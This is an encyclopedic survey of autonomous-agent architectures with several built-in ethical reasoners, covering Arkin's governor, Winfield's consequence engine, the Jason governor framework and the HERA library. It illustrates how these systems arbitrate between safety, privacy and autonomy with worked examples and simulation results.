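# Architectures for autonomous agents with several built-in ethical reasoners

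## What an ethical reasoner is and why an agent might have several

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to enable computer systems to reason about right and wrong. Some researchers design autonomous agents (robots or programs that choose their own actions) with more than one ethical reasoning module. An agent might have one module that assesses safety and another that assesses privacy, or a utilitarian module and a Kantian one. It also needs a procedure for turning their outputs into a single decision. Most of these agents are research prototypes. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) compares ten implementations of machine ethics, only three of which had gone through a user study.

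A robot in an elderly person's home shows what the modules are for. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes a person at risk of falling who lives with a monitoring robot. The robot is too weak to lift anyone but can call for help, and it has microphones, several cameras and a radio sensor that detects breathing through walls. Its owner can switch the sensors off for privacy, but the robot then cannot detect a fall. Schulz and colleagues suggest a "snooze" that limits how long the sensors stay off, though someone who falls during it may have to lie there until it ends.

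Suppose a woman has snoozed her robot for an hour and gone into the bathroom. Ten minutes later, a sensor in the hall floor, which she left on, registers a thud and then nothing. The robot could wait out the hour. It could look in with a thermal camera, which shows how she is lying but not the details of her face. Or it could call her daughter.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent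 processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, even when its principles conflict. Moor illustrates this kind with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

Agents with several built-in ethical reasoners belong to the explicit kind. They are not full agents, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, conclude from this that the developer or deployer has to make sure that the reasoning is ethical. (They draw the upper boundary a little differently from Moor. For them a full moral agent is one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong.)

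Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. A robot with a hard-wired one-hour snooze is an implicit agent, because its designer has already settled the trade-off between privacy and safety. It would be an explicit agent if it stored a value for each and compared them after the thud. A robot whose snooze grows shorter as its owner's health declines would fall somewhere in between.

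In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer implicit design to explicit reasoning wherever it is feasible, because people can then evaluate the agent's moral choices while they are still building it. They reserve explicit reasoning for environments too unpredictable or complex to plan for. A private home is arguably such an environment.

### How a BDI agent decides

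Several of the systems in this literature are BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agents. In a program, these are data. Beliefs are what the agent currently takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Most BDI programming languages are built around a reasoning cycle that turns perceptions into beliefs and uses the beliefs to select actions (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021, *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*). For the robot outside the bathroom, one pass through this cycle might go as follows.

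1. The agent polls its environment, and the new perceptions (a thud, no movement since) become beliefs.
2. It matches its beliefs against its goals, such as keeping its owner safe, and finds the plans that could serve them: wait, look or telephone.
3. It commits to one of these plans, which becomes its intention.
4. It carries out the next action in the plan and polls the environment again.

An ethical reasoner typically runs after the agent has found its candidate plans and before it commits to one, though the details vary between languages.

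### What a reasoner takes in and what it returns

Dennis and colleagues define an ethical reasoner as a system that uses an ethical encoding to recommend or allow some actions in a given situation. The encoding is the store of values: utilities for outcomes, say, or a list of obligations and prohibitions. They write the reasoner as a function:

ER : (L × EE × A) → P(A)

L is the language that describes the situation, EE is the set of possible encodings, A is the set of actions, and P(A) is the set of all subsets of A. The reasoner takes a situation, an encoding and some options, and returns the options it recommends or permits. The definition leaves L, EE and A loosely specified because existing systems store very different things.

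Their toy example is a smart home that decides whether to switch off a light. The evening encoding gives +1 to the light being off, which saves electricity, and −10 to poor visibility. Switching off the light would bring about both, for a total of −9, so it stays on. At night the home uses the same function but loads another encoding, in which poor visibility counts 0. The total is now +1, so the light goes off.

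The set of options a reasoner returns may contain several, one or none. Two reasoners given the same situation and options may return sets with no option in common, so an agent with several reasoners needs a combination rule, a procedure that maps their verdicts to one choice. Some reasoners return more than "permitted" or "forbidden", such as a rank, a score or an argument.

The encoding depends on the ethical theory behind it. Under utilitarianism, the agent adds up the good and bad that each action brings about and picks the action with the highest total. The philosopher W. D. Ross's version of duty-based ethics starts from a list of duties, such as keeping faith, preventing harm and being just, any of which may have to give way to another. Kantian ethics requires an agent to act only on maxims fit for everyone, and never to use a person merely as a means. Under virtue ethics, the agent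 should do what someone of good character would do.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that each theory needs its own representation of the situation. Utilitarianism works on numerical values, deontology (the family that includes duty-based and Kantian ethics) on duties, and virtue ethics on moral character, so a reasoner that checks for broken promises cannot use a table of utilities.

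### Three ways to divide one decision

"Several reasoners" can mean one per ethical feature, one per ethical theory or one per stakeholder. These designs divide the bathroom decision differently.

An ethical feature is one ethically relevant aspect of an option, such as its effect on privacy. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose a separate "evidential reasoner" for each feature and an arbiter that decides based on their reports. A privacy reasoner would rank waiting best, the thermal camera next and the telephone call last, since the call brings in another person. A safety reasoner would rank them in the opposite order. The two rankings do not contradict each other, because each assesses a different feature. The only hard ethical question, how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth, is left to the arbiter. An evidential reasoner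 is therefore only part of an ethical reasoner in the formal sense, because it assesses the options but does not choose among them.

When an agent has one reasoner per ethical theory, all the reasoners use the same facts but apply different criteria for what makes an act right. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), the system that Dennis and colleagues used, works this way, with utilitarian and Kantian reasoners among others. The bathroom case can illustrate the utilitarian calculation, using invented numbers and leaving the telephone aside. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has fallen, an hour on the floor counts as −100, a thermal glance counts as −5, and a prompt rescue prevents the harm. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.2 × −100 = −20 and looking has −5, so the reasoner chooses to look. If the chance of a fall were below 5%, it would choose to wait.

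A duty-based reasoner would treat the snooze as something like a promise, which conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, so it needs a stored priority between the two. A Kantian reasoner that checks whether anyone is used merely as a means would let the robot look in for the woman's own good, but not only to collect images for training other robots. A virtue-based reasoner might favour knocking and calling out, as a tactful carer would, although that option was not on the list.

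The design with one reasoner per stakeholder comes from *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), which proposes a moral advisor inside an artificial agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a practical reason for building the stakeholders' views into the agent, which is that it may have to decide too quickly for them to send it their views. The designers instead write down each stakeholder's norms in symbolic form, and an "avatar" for that stakeholder inside the agent produces arguments from them. For the bathroom, there might be avatars for the woman, her daughter and the company that supplies the robot. The woman's norm might be that nobody looks unless she calls, the daughter's that the robot checks every suspected fall at once, and the company's that a nurse is told about each one. These parties may well share a moral theory and all care about both privacy and safety,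 but they disagree about whose rule holds in that bathroom.

The designs can also be nested. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before deployment, such as owners, regulators and the people it affects. A dispute between stakeholders can therefore become a conflict between the system's theories. A utilitarian reasoner still needs an estimate of the harm to privacy, which a per-feature module provides.

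### Why several, and why perhaps one

One reason to give an agent several ethical reasoners is that an ethical choice can have more than one objective. Dennis and Fisher reviewed the main implemented systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that all of them assume a situation may have several ethical impacts at once. They expect most everyday decisions to involve at most one ethical feature, and answering the front door may involve none. But when a decision involves two, the system must choose between them, and "human well-being" is too abstract to capture easily in a function for a machine to maximise. Even declining a request can create a conflict. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) is set in a care home, where a robot may refuse an errand to protect a resident's privacy, but explaining the refusal honestly could reveal the private information.

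Different features also call for different evidence. A robot can simulate the next few seconds to predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation is not effective for establishing risks to a person's free will, and is probably insufficient for working out how information travels among family members and health workers. Evidence about one feature can also fail while evidence about the others remains sound. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes an invented case in which a woman called Rose falls at home without her alert bracelet. She is too weak for her robot to hear her from more than two metres away, and the robot's link to the home's central hub keeps dropping out. A separate safety module could at least report that its information was poor, a warning that is easy to lose when all the features are merged into a single score.

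Disagreement about ethics is another reason an agent might have several reasoners. Nallur found no consensus among technologists on which ethics to implement and little among moral philosophers, and he notes that different theories might plausibly be correct in different situations. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about agents that learn from rewards, which may need to combine several ethical perspectives in one environment. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) presents a model, built with a benchmark of 450 cases, whose output represents moral reasoning as a distribution over consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), virtue ethics and deontology.

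These considerations support different designs. The point about evidence favours a separate module for each feature, but it is no reason to install two moral theories. Disagreement favours representing several theories or stakeholders, but only where the parties cannot settle it before the robot goes into service.

Some designers have used only one ethical reasoner. The Utilibot project, an architecture for robots in the home, combines Bayesian networks (models of how likely various facts are, given others) with a planner that maximises expected utility. Such a robot would weigh privacy and safety as two terms in one sum, so it would not need a separate way to arbitrate between them. Kolker and colleagues object that this puts every outcome on a single scale without any agreed method for doing so. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death,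 which they find contrary to intuition. As long as injuries simply add up, any other fixed ratio would also make some number of them as bad as a death.

An agent may also need only one reasoner if people agree on the rules it should follow. Nallur speculates that writing ethics for one domain at a time might be a stepping stone, since people expect different conduct from a car than from a healthcare robot. If home carers had a settled rule about when to intrude on a client, the robot could follow it. A single reasoner also need not be tied to one theory. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent with one ethics module and one reasoning unit that works with normative reasons, and contrasts it with approaches that commit the agent to a particular ethical standpoint. Existing systems vary, and the survey *Implementations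 in Machine Ethics* (2020) has separate categories for deontological systems, hybrids in which one theory dominates another, and systems with configurable ethics.

The formal definition narrows this dispute. Several reasoners joined by a fixed combination rule count as a single ethical reasoner, because together they take in a situation, encodings and options and return a set of options. The remaining question is whether keeping the parts separate is worthwhile. Separation lets engineers test each part and lets people see which consideration was overridden, but somebody has to justify the combination rule, and much of the original disagreement may return at that point.

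All of these designs are embedded, meaning the ethical reasoning runs as part of the agent while it decides. External ethics consists of constraints that designers, separate monitors, people or institutions impose on the agent, such as keeping an industrial robot in a segregated work area that only trained staff may enter. The distinction is not always sharp. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that can veto a weapon system's proposed actions, is separate from the part of the system that deliberates but belongs to the same machine.

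## Governors with several evidential reasoners and one arbiter

Arkin's ethical governor was probably the first working example of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine, and Dennis and Fisher note that researchers generally credit it as such. Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built it to restrain an armed drone and tested it only in simulation. The governor has a single evidential reasoner, but it separates collecting evidence from making a judgement based on it, and later designers kept that separation when they added more reasoners.

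### Arkin's governor

The governor sits between the drone's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the evidential reasoner turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark. A second component checks these statements against stored constraints. Prohibitions from the laws of war apply on every mission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission can add other prohibitions, as well as obligations such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

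The governor vetoes the attack if any active prohibition applies or if no obligation requires it. Otherwise, another component searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little collateral damage. If every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor vetoes the attack.

In one simulated scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the settings permitted limited collateral damage for such a target.

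Both outcomes depend on correct evidence. Dennis and Fisher point out that the designers assumed targets would be identified accurately and gave the system the information it needed as part of each scenario. The scenarios therefore illustrate how the constraints work when the evidence is correct. The simulation did not address whether a drone's sensors could supply correct evidence in a war.

In a later version for healthcare, the governor can start actions as well as veto them. It monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease often weakens control of the facial muscles, so caregivers miss non-verbal cues and the relationship can suffer. The evidential reasoner looks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and a set of rules selects a response, which may be a spoken remark or a gesture.

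### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory collected evidence by simulation. Robohub's *Ethical robots* outlines the basic procedure, in which the robot generates possible next actions, tries each one in an internal model, evaluates how safe the consequences are and inhibits the unsafe actions. Its ordinary controller then chooses among the rest.

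The simulation also includes nearby people and robots, with simplifying assumptions about their movements and destinations. This lets the robot predict harm that would result from its own inaction, such as a person walking into a hole that the robot could have blocked. To act on such a prediction, the robot has to compare its options as well as filter them. According to Dennis and Fisher, the engine scores each option with a weighted sum of how close any humans come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger and how close the robot gets to its goal, then picks the option with the highest total.

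An invented example shows how this can make a robot leave its route. Suppose each metre between the person and the hole is worth 10 points, each metre between the robot and the hole 1 point, and each metre of progress towards the robot's goal 2 points. If the robot carries on, the person reaches the hole, while the robot stays 3 metres from the hole and advances 2 metres, for a score of 0 + 3 + 4 = 7. If it intercepts the person, the person stops 1 metre short of the hole, while the robot ends up half a metre from the hole and makes no progress, for a score of 10 + 0.5 + 0 = 10.5. The robot therefore intercepts the person, because that option scores higher.

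Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tried this on small physical robots called e-pucks and showed that a robot could sometimes choose an action that compromised its own safety to keep a second robot from harm. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) called the result a minimally ethical robot and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group that had equipped real robots with moral principles, and described the principles as limited in both cases.

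The e-puck version evaluated every action on a coarse grid of possible movements. A later version on Nao humanoid robots evaluated only a sample of the options, generated by its underlying controller. Dennis and Fisher noted that the controller must already have been using ethical considerations implicitly, because the ethical layer could only choose from the options it received. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, later described a separate ethical layer that can propose its own actions when none of the controller's are acceptable.

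The version that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) worked with also replaces the weighted sum with a logic that compares predicted outcomes by how severe each one is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. A reader can see directly from the logic that harm to a human takes priority, whereas in the weighted sum that priority depends on whether somebody chose large enough numbers.

### From one evidential reasoner to several

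Simulation suits safety because collisions and falls depend mostly on where things are and how they move. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* explains that Winfield started with simulation because a robot can use it to estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duty-based or virtue ethics.

Even a robot that judges actions only by their consequences needs different kinds of evidence for different ethical features. The robot outside the bathroom could simulate its own route to the door, but a model of physical movement can't show whether a thermal image would intrude on the woman's privacy. That depends on what she has agreed to and who might see the image. Dennis and Fisher allow that simulating flows of information might be enough to assess privacy on social media, though probably not in a family.

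Their example for autonomy is smoking. People may smoke in their own homes, although society makes some effort to ensure that they know the risks. A home-support robot might therefore ask its owner whether he knows the risks and, if he does, let him smoke without intervening again. The robot has to ask because it needs his answer as evidence.

Dennis and Fisher's design accommodates this variety by giving each feature its own evidential reasoner. The underlying autonomous system sends its options to the arbiter. Each evidential reasoner assesses these options by whatever method suits its feature and converts the results into logical statements or equations. The arbiter reasons over the results and sends its decision back to the autonomous system. The diagram in Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* has four evidential reasoners, for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. Dennis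 and Fisher expect the same architecture to handle social norms such as politeness, because these also conflict with one another and sometimes require a robot to take the initiative.

They want the arbiter to be declarative, meaning that its program mainly specifies which conclusions follow from which facts and leaves the order of computation to the programming language. A rule such as "a serious risk to life outweighs any loss of privacy" could then appear in the program in roughly that form. People could inspect the rule before the robot went into service, and the robot could cite it afterwards.

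Dividing the work between evidential reasoners and an arbiter also separates the engineering problems. The evidential reasoners have to assess the situation in time. A safety reasoner, for example, may have to finish a simulation before somebody reaches a hole. The arbiter then has to resolve conflicts between features quickly and make its decision understandable. Engineers can check the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the reports it receives. This makes each check easier, but a proof about the arbiter would not reveal that a thermal camera had mistaken a radiator for a person.

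Dennis and Fisher did not settle whether the arbiter or the reasoners may suggest new actions, or whether a report should include the certainty of a harm, its severity and the number of people affected. They also did not settle what counts as one feature. An earlier system for unmanned aircraft had treated collisions with people and collisions with other aircraft as separate features, though both concern safety. Dennis and Fisher wrote that the architecture solved none of the challenges they had identified, and that they intended to implement it and use it to work on those challenges.

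### The implementation in Jason

Cardoso, Ene and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem*, built an initial version of a governor with two evidential reasoners. The safety reasoner simulated physical outcomes, much like Winfield's engine. The autonomy reasoner used its history to recommend how to respect a human's autonomy. Both sent their recommendations to an arbiter, which used utilitarianism to choose between them. The two reasoners collected evidence in different ways, but the program suited only one domain.

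Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, turned this into a general framework. They wrote it in Jason, a widely used programming language for BDI agents, and published the code. A set of evidential reasoners suggests actions, an arbiter chooses among them, and an execution agent carries out the choice. Each is a BDI agent, and together they make up the governor. A single agent could have done all of this, but Cardoso and colleagues preferred to keep potentially conflicting reasoners apart. The framework supplies the messages that the agents exchange, and a developer adds the rules for a particular application. The framework does not change Jason's reasoning cycle.

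A decision proceeds as follows.

1. When the system starts, every agent broadcasts its name and role. The execution agent now knows which reasoners to ask, the reasoners know where to send their answers, and the arbiter knows how many answers to expect.
2. The execution agent reaches a decision that the developer has marked as needing ethical reasoning. It sends every evidential reasoner a request to suggest an action.
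3. Each evidential reasoner applies its own rules and beliefs and picks one action. It sends the arbiter its type (safety, say), the action and a "statement" about the action, which can be a utility or a simple yes, no or maybe.
4. The arbiter counts the suggestions as they come in. When it has one from every reasoner, it applies its combination rule and sends the result to the execution agent.
5. The execution agent carries out the chosen action. If the arbiter has sent a list, the execution agent first picks one action from it.

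The arbiter processes each suggestion without interruption, because two arriving together could otherwise make the count wrong. But the generic code sets no time limit for replies, so a single evidential reasoner that failed to reply would hold up the whole decision.

This differs from the 2018 proposal, in which the evidential reasoners only assessed the options. In the Jason framework, the request in step 2 does not include a list of options, and each reasoner returns a single recommendation. Each evidential reasoner therefore meets the formal definition of an ethical reasoner, but always returns a set containing one action.

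Because the reasoners now propose actions themselves, the governor can initiate actions as well as veto them, a possibility that Dennis and Fisher had left open. However, the arbiter receives much less information. It gets the safety reasoner's recommendation and the strength of that recommendation, but not how the safety reasoner would rate the action that the autonomy reasoner recommends.

### How the utilitarian arbiter chooses

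The framework has two combination rules, which Cardoso and colleagues call utilitarian and deontic. Under the utilitarian rule, the statement attached to each recommendation is a number. The arbiter multiplies this number by a weight for the type of reasoner that made the recommendation, then selects the recommendation with the highest result.

Suppose a robot is looking after a person who works near radiation. The person is close to a highly radioactive spot and the robot is some distance away, so the safety reasoner recommends moving closer, with a utility of 3. The person is also annoyed that the robot has been hovering nearby, so the autonomy reasoner recommends staying put, also with a utility of 3. Safety has a multiplier of 1.2 and autonomy a multiplier of 1, so moving closer scores 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, staying put scores 3 × 1 = 3, and the robot moves closer. If the radiation were only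 of medium strength, the safety reasoner would assign moving closer a utility of 2. Moving closer would then score 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and the robot would stay put.

Cardoso and colleagues call this rule utilitarian, but it only compares the safety reasoner's number for moving closer with the autonomy reasoner's number for staying put. It ignores the loss of autonomy from moving closer and the danger of staying put, so it does not add up the good and bad effects of each action.

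This can exclude a good compromise. Suppose the privacy and safety reasoners in the bathroom case assign these scores:

| Option | Privacy score | Safety score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Look with the thermal camera | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Call the daughter | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Looking with the thermal camera scores close to the best option on both features and has easily the highest sum. But the privacy reasoner sends only "wait, 10" and the safety reasoner sends only "call, 10". With a multiplier of 1.2 for safety, the robot calls the daughter. No choice of multipliers would make the robot use the camera, because the arbiter never receives that option. The same would happen to any option that every reasoner ranked second, however small the gap to first place.

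A developer could fix this by having each evidential reasoner send a score for every option, as the 2018 proposal implies. The agents would then need a shared list of options, and the developer would have to decide whether to add the scores or combine them another way.

### A robot, a worker and some radiation

Cardoso and colleagues tested the utilitarian rule in a small simulation. A robot and a simulated human, controlled by another program, move around a two-dimensional grid where some cells have low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) radiation. The human keeps visiting a set of goal positions, and the robot tries to keep it out of the radiation. After a warning, the human avoids radioactive cells where it can.

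When there is danger, the safety reasoner recommends approaching the human if the robot is far away and issuing a warning if it is near. Either action has a utility of 3 for red cells, 2 for orange and 1 for yellow. When there is no danger and the robot is near, the safety reasoner recommends staying put, with a utility of 1. The autonomy reasoner recommends keeping a distance. The program counts the human as annoyed after the robot has been in the human's cell or a neighbouring one for at least four consecutive steps. Keeping a distance has a utility of 3 if the human is annoyed and 1 or 2 otherwise.

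They ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of four pairs of multipliers. The annoyance column gives the longest unbroken stretch, in steps.

| Multipliers (safety / autonomy) | Warnings | Red cells entered | Orange cells entered | Yellow cells entered | Longest annoyance | Safety choices | Autonomy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 / 1 | 79 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 166 | 34 |
| 3 / 1.5 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 168 | 32 |
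| 1 / 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 13 | 187 |
| 1 / 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

In the second row, safety has twice the weight of autonomy, up from 1.2 times in the first. The longest period of annoyance rises from 4 steps to 10, but the human enters the same number of radioactive cells. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the extra weight makes the robot follow the human more but does not produce more warnings, because warnings already had high utilities.

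The utilities show that the extra weight reverses the result in only one kind of dangerous situation, when an annoyed human is near an orange cell. Safety used to lose there by 2.4 to 3 and now wins by 6 to 4.5, so the robot approaches or stays to give a warning instead of keeping away. With a multiplier of 1.2, safety already won at every level of radiation when the human was in danger and not annoyed, because the autonomy reasoner's recommendation then has a utility of only 1. It also won, by 3.6 to 3, when an annoyed human was near a red cell.

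The new weights also create a tie when the robot is near a human who is safe and not annoyed. The safety reasoner's advice to stay put scores 1 × 3 = 3, and the autonomy reasoner's advice to move away scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The arbiter replaces its current best choice only when it finds a higher score, so it keeps whichever recommendation it reads first, and the robot may stay near the human for no ethical reason.

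Ties matter even more in the third row. With these multipliers, safety's highest possible score is 3 × 1 = 3, and autonomy's lowest is 1 × 3 = 3. Safety can never outscore autonomy, so all 13 of its choices, which match the 13 warnings, must have come from ties. If the arbiter had processed the recommendations in the other order, autonomy would have made every decision, as it did in the fourth row. In that row, autonomy's lowest score was 3.5, the robot gave no warnings, and the human walked into red cells three times.

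So a small change in a multiplier can have no effect or a large one, depending on whether it reverses a comparison between a few whole numbers. A developer who saw only the multipliers would struggle to predict which. Cardoso and colleagues present the simulation as a way to explore such effects before choosing weights, and it is useful for that. But it is weak evidence about how the weights affect safety, because each setting was run only once, on one map. For instance, the difference between 79 and 77 warnings may not be meaningful.

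### Yes, no and maybe in a smart home

The deontic rule uses verdicts of yes, no or maybe. Cardoso and colleagues demonstrated it with a case, adapted from the Jiminy design, in which a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's bedroom. Each of the four evidential reasoners has a priority rank from 1 (highest) to 4 and one action it can suggest, to which it attaches a verdict according to the circumstances.

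| Reasoner | Rank | Action | Yes if | Verdict in the sample run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | Warn the parents | The parents are at home | No |
| Legal | 2 | Warn the authorities | Smoking by minors is illegal, it has happened before and the parents are out | No |
| Privacy | 3 | Warn the teenager | This is the first time | Yes |
| Reliability | 4 | Log the activity | Logging is on and there is enough smoke | Maybe |

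The arbiter sends every action marked yes to the execution agent. If there are none, it sends the action marked maybe whose reasoner has the highest rank. It discards actions marked no, and if none remain, the home does nothing. In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner returned yes, so the home warned the teenager.

The ranks apply only to actions marked maybe, and only when no action has a yes. A yes from the lowest-ranked reasoner, reliability, therefore overrides a maybe from the highest-ranked, safety. If the parents are at home and the teenager has never smoked there before, safety and privacy both return yes, and the execution agent takes whichever action comes first in the list, regardless of rank. Cardoso and colleagues note that a developer could write a more elaborate way to choose.

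They also remark that this rule is closer to the classical ethical governors than the utilitarian one is. Like those governors, the arbiter filters the options and can let several through. But a prohibition in Arkin's governor blocks an attack regardless of the reasons for it, whereas a "no" in the smart home only withdraws the reasoner's own suggestion. The privacy reasoner can return "no" to warning the teenager, but it cannot object when the legal reasoner suggests reporting the teenager to the authorities, which is arguably the greater intrusion.

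The sample run also shows how missing information can look like an ethical verdict. Cardoso and colleagues ran it without giving the agents any facts about the situation, and the program treats anything it does not believe as false. The legal reasoner had no belief that smoking by minors was illegal, so it concluded that it was legal and returned "no". The safety reasoner also returned "no", because it had no belief that the parents were at home. In a real home, the system would need to distinguish between knowing that the parents are out and not having checked.

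### What developers have to supply

Both case studies rely on numbers or ranks that developers set by hand, of which the multipliers are the most visible. The basic utilities in the radiation grid already contain an ethical judgement, because a human who is annoyed and a human who is near high radiation both produce a 3, so the program treats them as equally urgent before it applies the multipliers. Running the simulation can show the consequences of that judgement, but somebody has to decide whether a worker's irritation should ever compete with radiation exposure, and the framework has no method for deciding this.

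Developers also mark in advance which actions need ethical reasoning. The execution agent performs all other actions without consulting the evidential reasoners. This saves time on harmless actions, but it relies on developers to foresee which actions are harmless. For example, opening a curtain might be harmless in most rooms but invade someone's privacy in a particular room.

The framework supports only one execution agent. In a care home with two robots, the evidential reasoners might receive two requests at nearly the same time. The arbiter counts suggestions without recording which robot made the request, so it could compare safety advice for one robot with autonomy advice for the other. Cardoso and colleagues expect that minor modifications would let the framework support several execution agents. Each request would have to name the robot that sent it, and the evidential reasoners and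 the arbiter would have to keep the requests separate.

The evidential reasoners also have to use the same form of verdict, which limits the variety that motivated the architecture. They can collect evidence in different ways, but they must all report a utility, or all report yes, no or maybe. The arbiter could not compare a 3 from a safety reasoner with a "no" from an autonomy reasoner. Cardoso and colleagues planned to have each evidential reasoner send a formula with its recommendation, stating the reason for the choice and the beliefs it used. A utilitarian safety reasoner could then work alongside a deontic autonomy reasoner, if someone also extended the arbiter to choose between such different kinds of advice. Cardoso and colleagues said that researchers had only just begun to study that problem.

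## Running several ethical theories on one model of the situation

The software library HERA has one reasoner per ethical theory. Its users describe the situation once, in a causal model that all the reasoners share. Each theory is a logical test that a program runs on this model. In Cardoso and colleagues' framework, by contrast, each evidential reasoner has its own beliefs about the situation.

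*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives three reasons for building several ethical theories into a robot. A plan that several theories permit may be acceptable to more people. When the theories disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral personalities. The researchers put the HERA library on a prototype robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses moral dilemmas with people, and their experiments suggested that it helped some people reflect on their own moral views.

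### What the model contains

A HERA model describes everything as either true or false, except for utilities, which are numbers. The table lists the model's parts, with examples from a smart home.

| Part | What it holds | Example | Reasoners that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | Turn on the lights | All |
| B | Background facts | There is a fire | All |
| C | Consequences | People can see | All |
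| F | Mechanisms, which fix when each consequence is true | People can see if it is daytime or the lights are on | All |
| W | Options, each an action together with the background facts | Turn on the lights during a fire | All |
| u | Utilities | Lights on: −1 | Utilitarian, double effect |
| I | Intended consequences of each action | People leave the house | Double effect |
| P | Moral patients, the people whose interests count | The residents | Kantian |
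| K | Whether something affects a patient positively or negatively | Safety affects the residents positively | Kantian |
| G | Goals of each action | The residents are safe | Kantian |

Dennis and colleagues explain that HERA keeps one combined model and that each reasoner accesses only the parts relevant to it. A designer who wants to add a theory can therefore reuse the actions, facts and mechanisms, and add only what else the theory needs. I and G both record what an action is for, so a designer who fills in both has to keep them consistent.

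A mechanism looks like this, where ∨ means "or":

people_can_see := daylight ∨ lights_on

Mechanisms are not allowed to form a cycle, so the program can work out the consequences one after another, starting from the chosen action and the background facts.

### But-for causes

The Kantian and double-effect tests depend on what causes what. HERA uses "but-for" causation, an idea it takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the other would not have happened without it. In symbols:

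y ⇝ φ if and only if M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M<sub>¬y</sub>, w ⊨ ¬φ

Here M is the model, w is the chosen option, ⊨ means that a statement holds there, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". M<sub>¬y</sub> is the model after an intervention that makes y false, ignores any mechanism that would have made y true, and recalculates everything that depends on y.

In an otherwise dark house, an intervention that switches the lights off stops people from seeing, so the lights are a but-for cause of their seeing. The lights are not a cause in daylight, because the same intervention makes no difference.

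The definition gives odd results when an effect would have happened anyway. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, mention a person who is shot while already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, because the poison would have killed the victim without it. They kept the simple definition because their examples did not need a more elaborate one.

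### The utilitarian test

An action a is permissible if no available option has a higher total utility:

u(cons<sub>a</sub>) ≥ u(cons<sub>i</sub>) for every option i

The term cons<sub>a</sub> stands for everything that holds if the agent chooses a, and u adds up the utilities. The test does not depend on the agent's intentions or on whether harm is a means or a side effect.

### The Kantian test

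Lindner and Bentzen turn the Kantian ban on using anyone merely as a means, which is Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative, into a condition on every patient p, where → means "if … then":

Means(p) → End(p)

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On the narrow reading, a person is a means if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and helps to cause one of the goals. On the broad reading, anyone affected by the action or by something it causes is a means, whether or not this serves a goal.

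The choice matters in the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The narrow reading permits the diversion because the one person's death is not a means to saving the five, who would be safe even if that person survived. The broad reading forbids it because it kills someone who gains nothing from the rescue. Lindner and Bentzen let the person building the model decide which reading suits the application.

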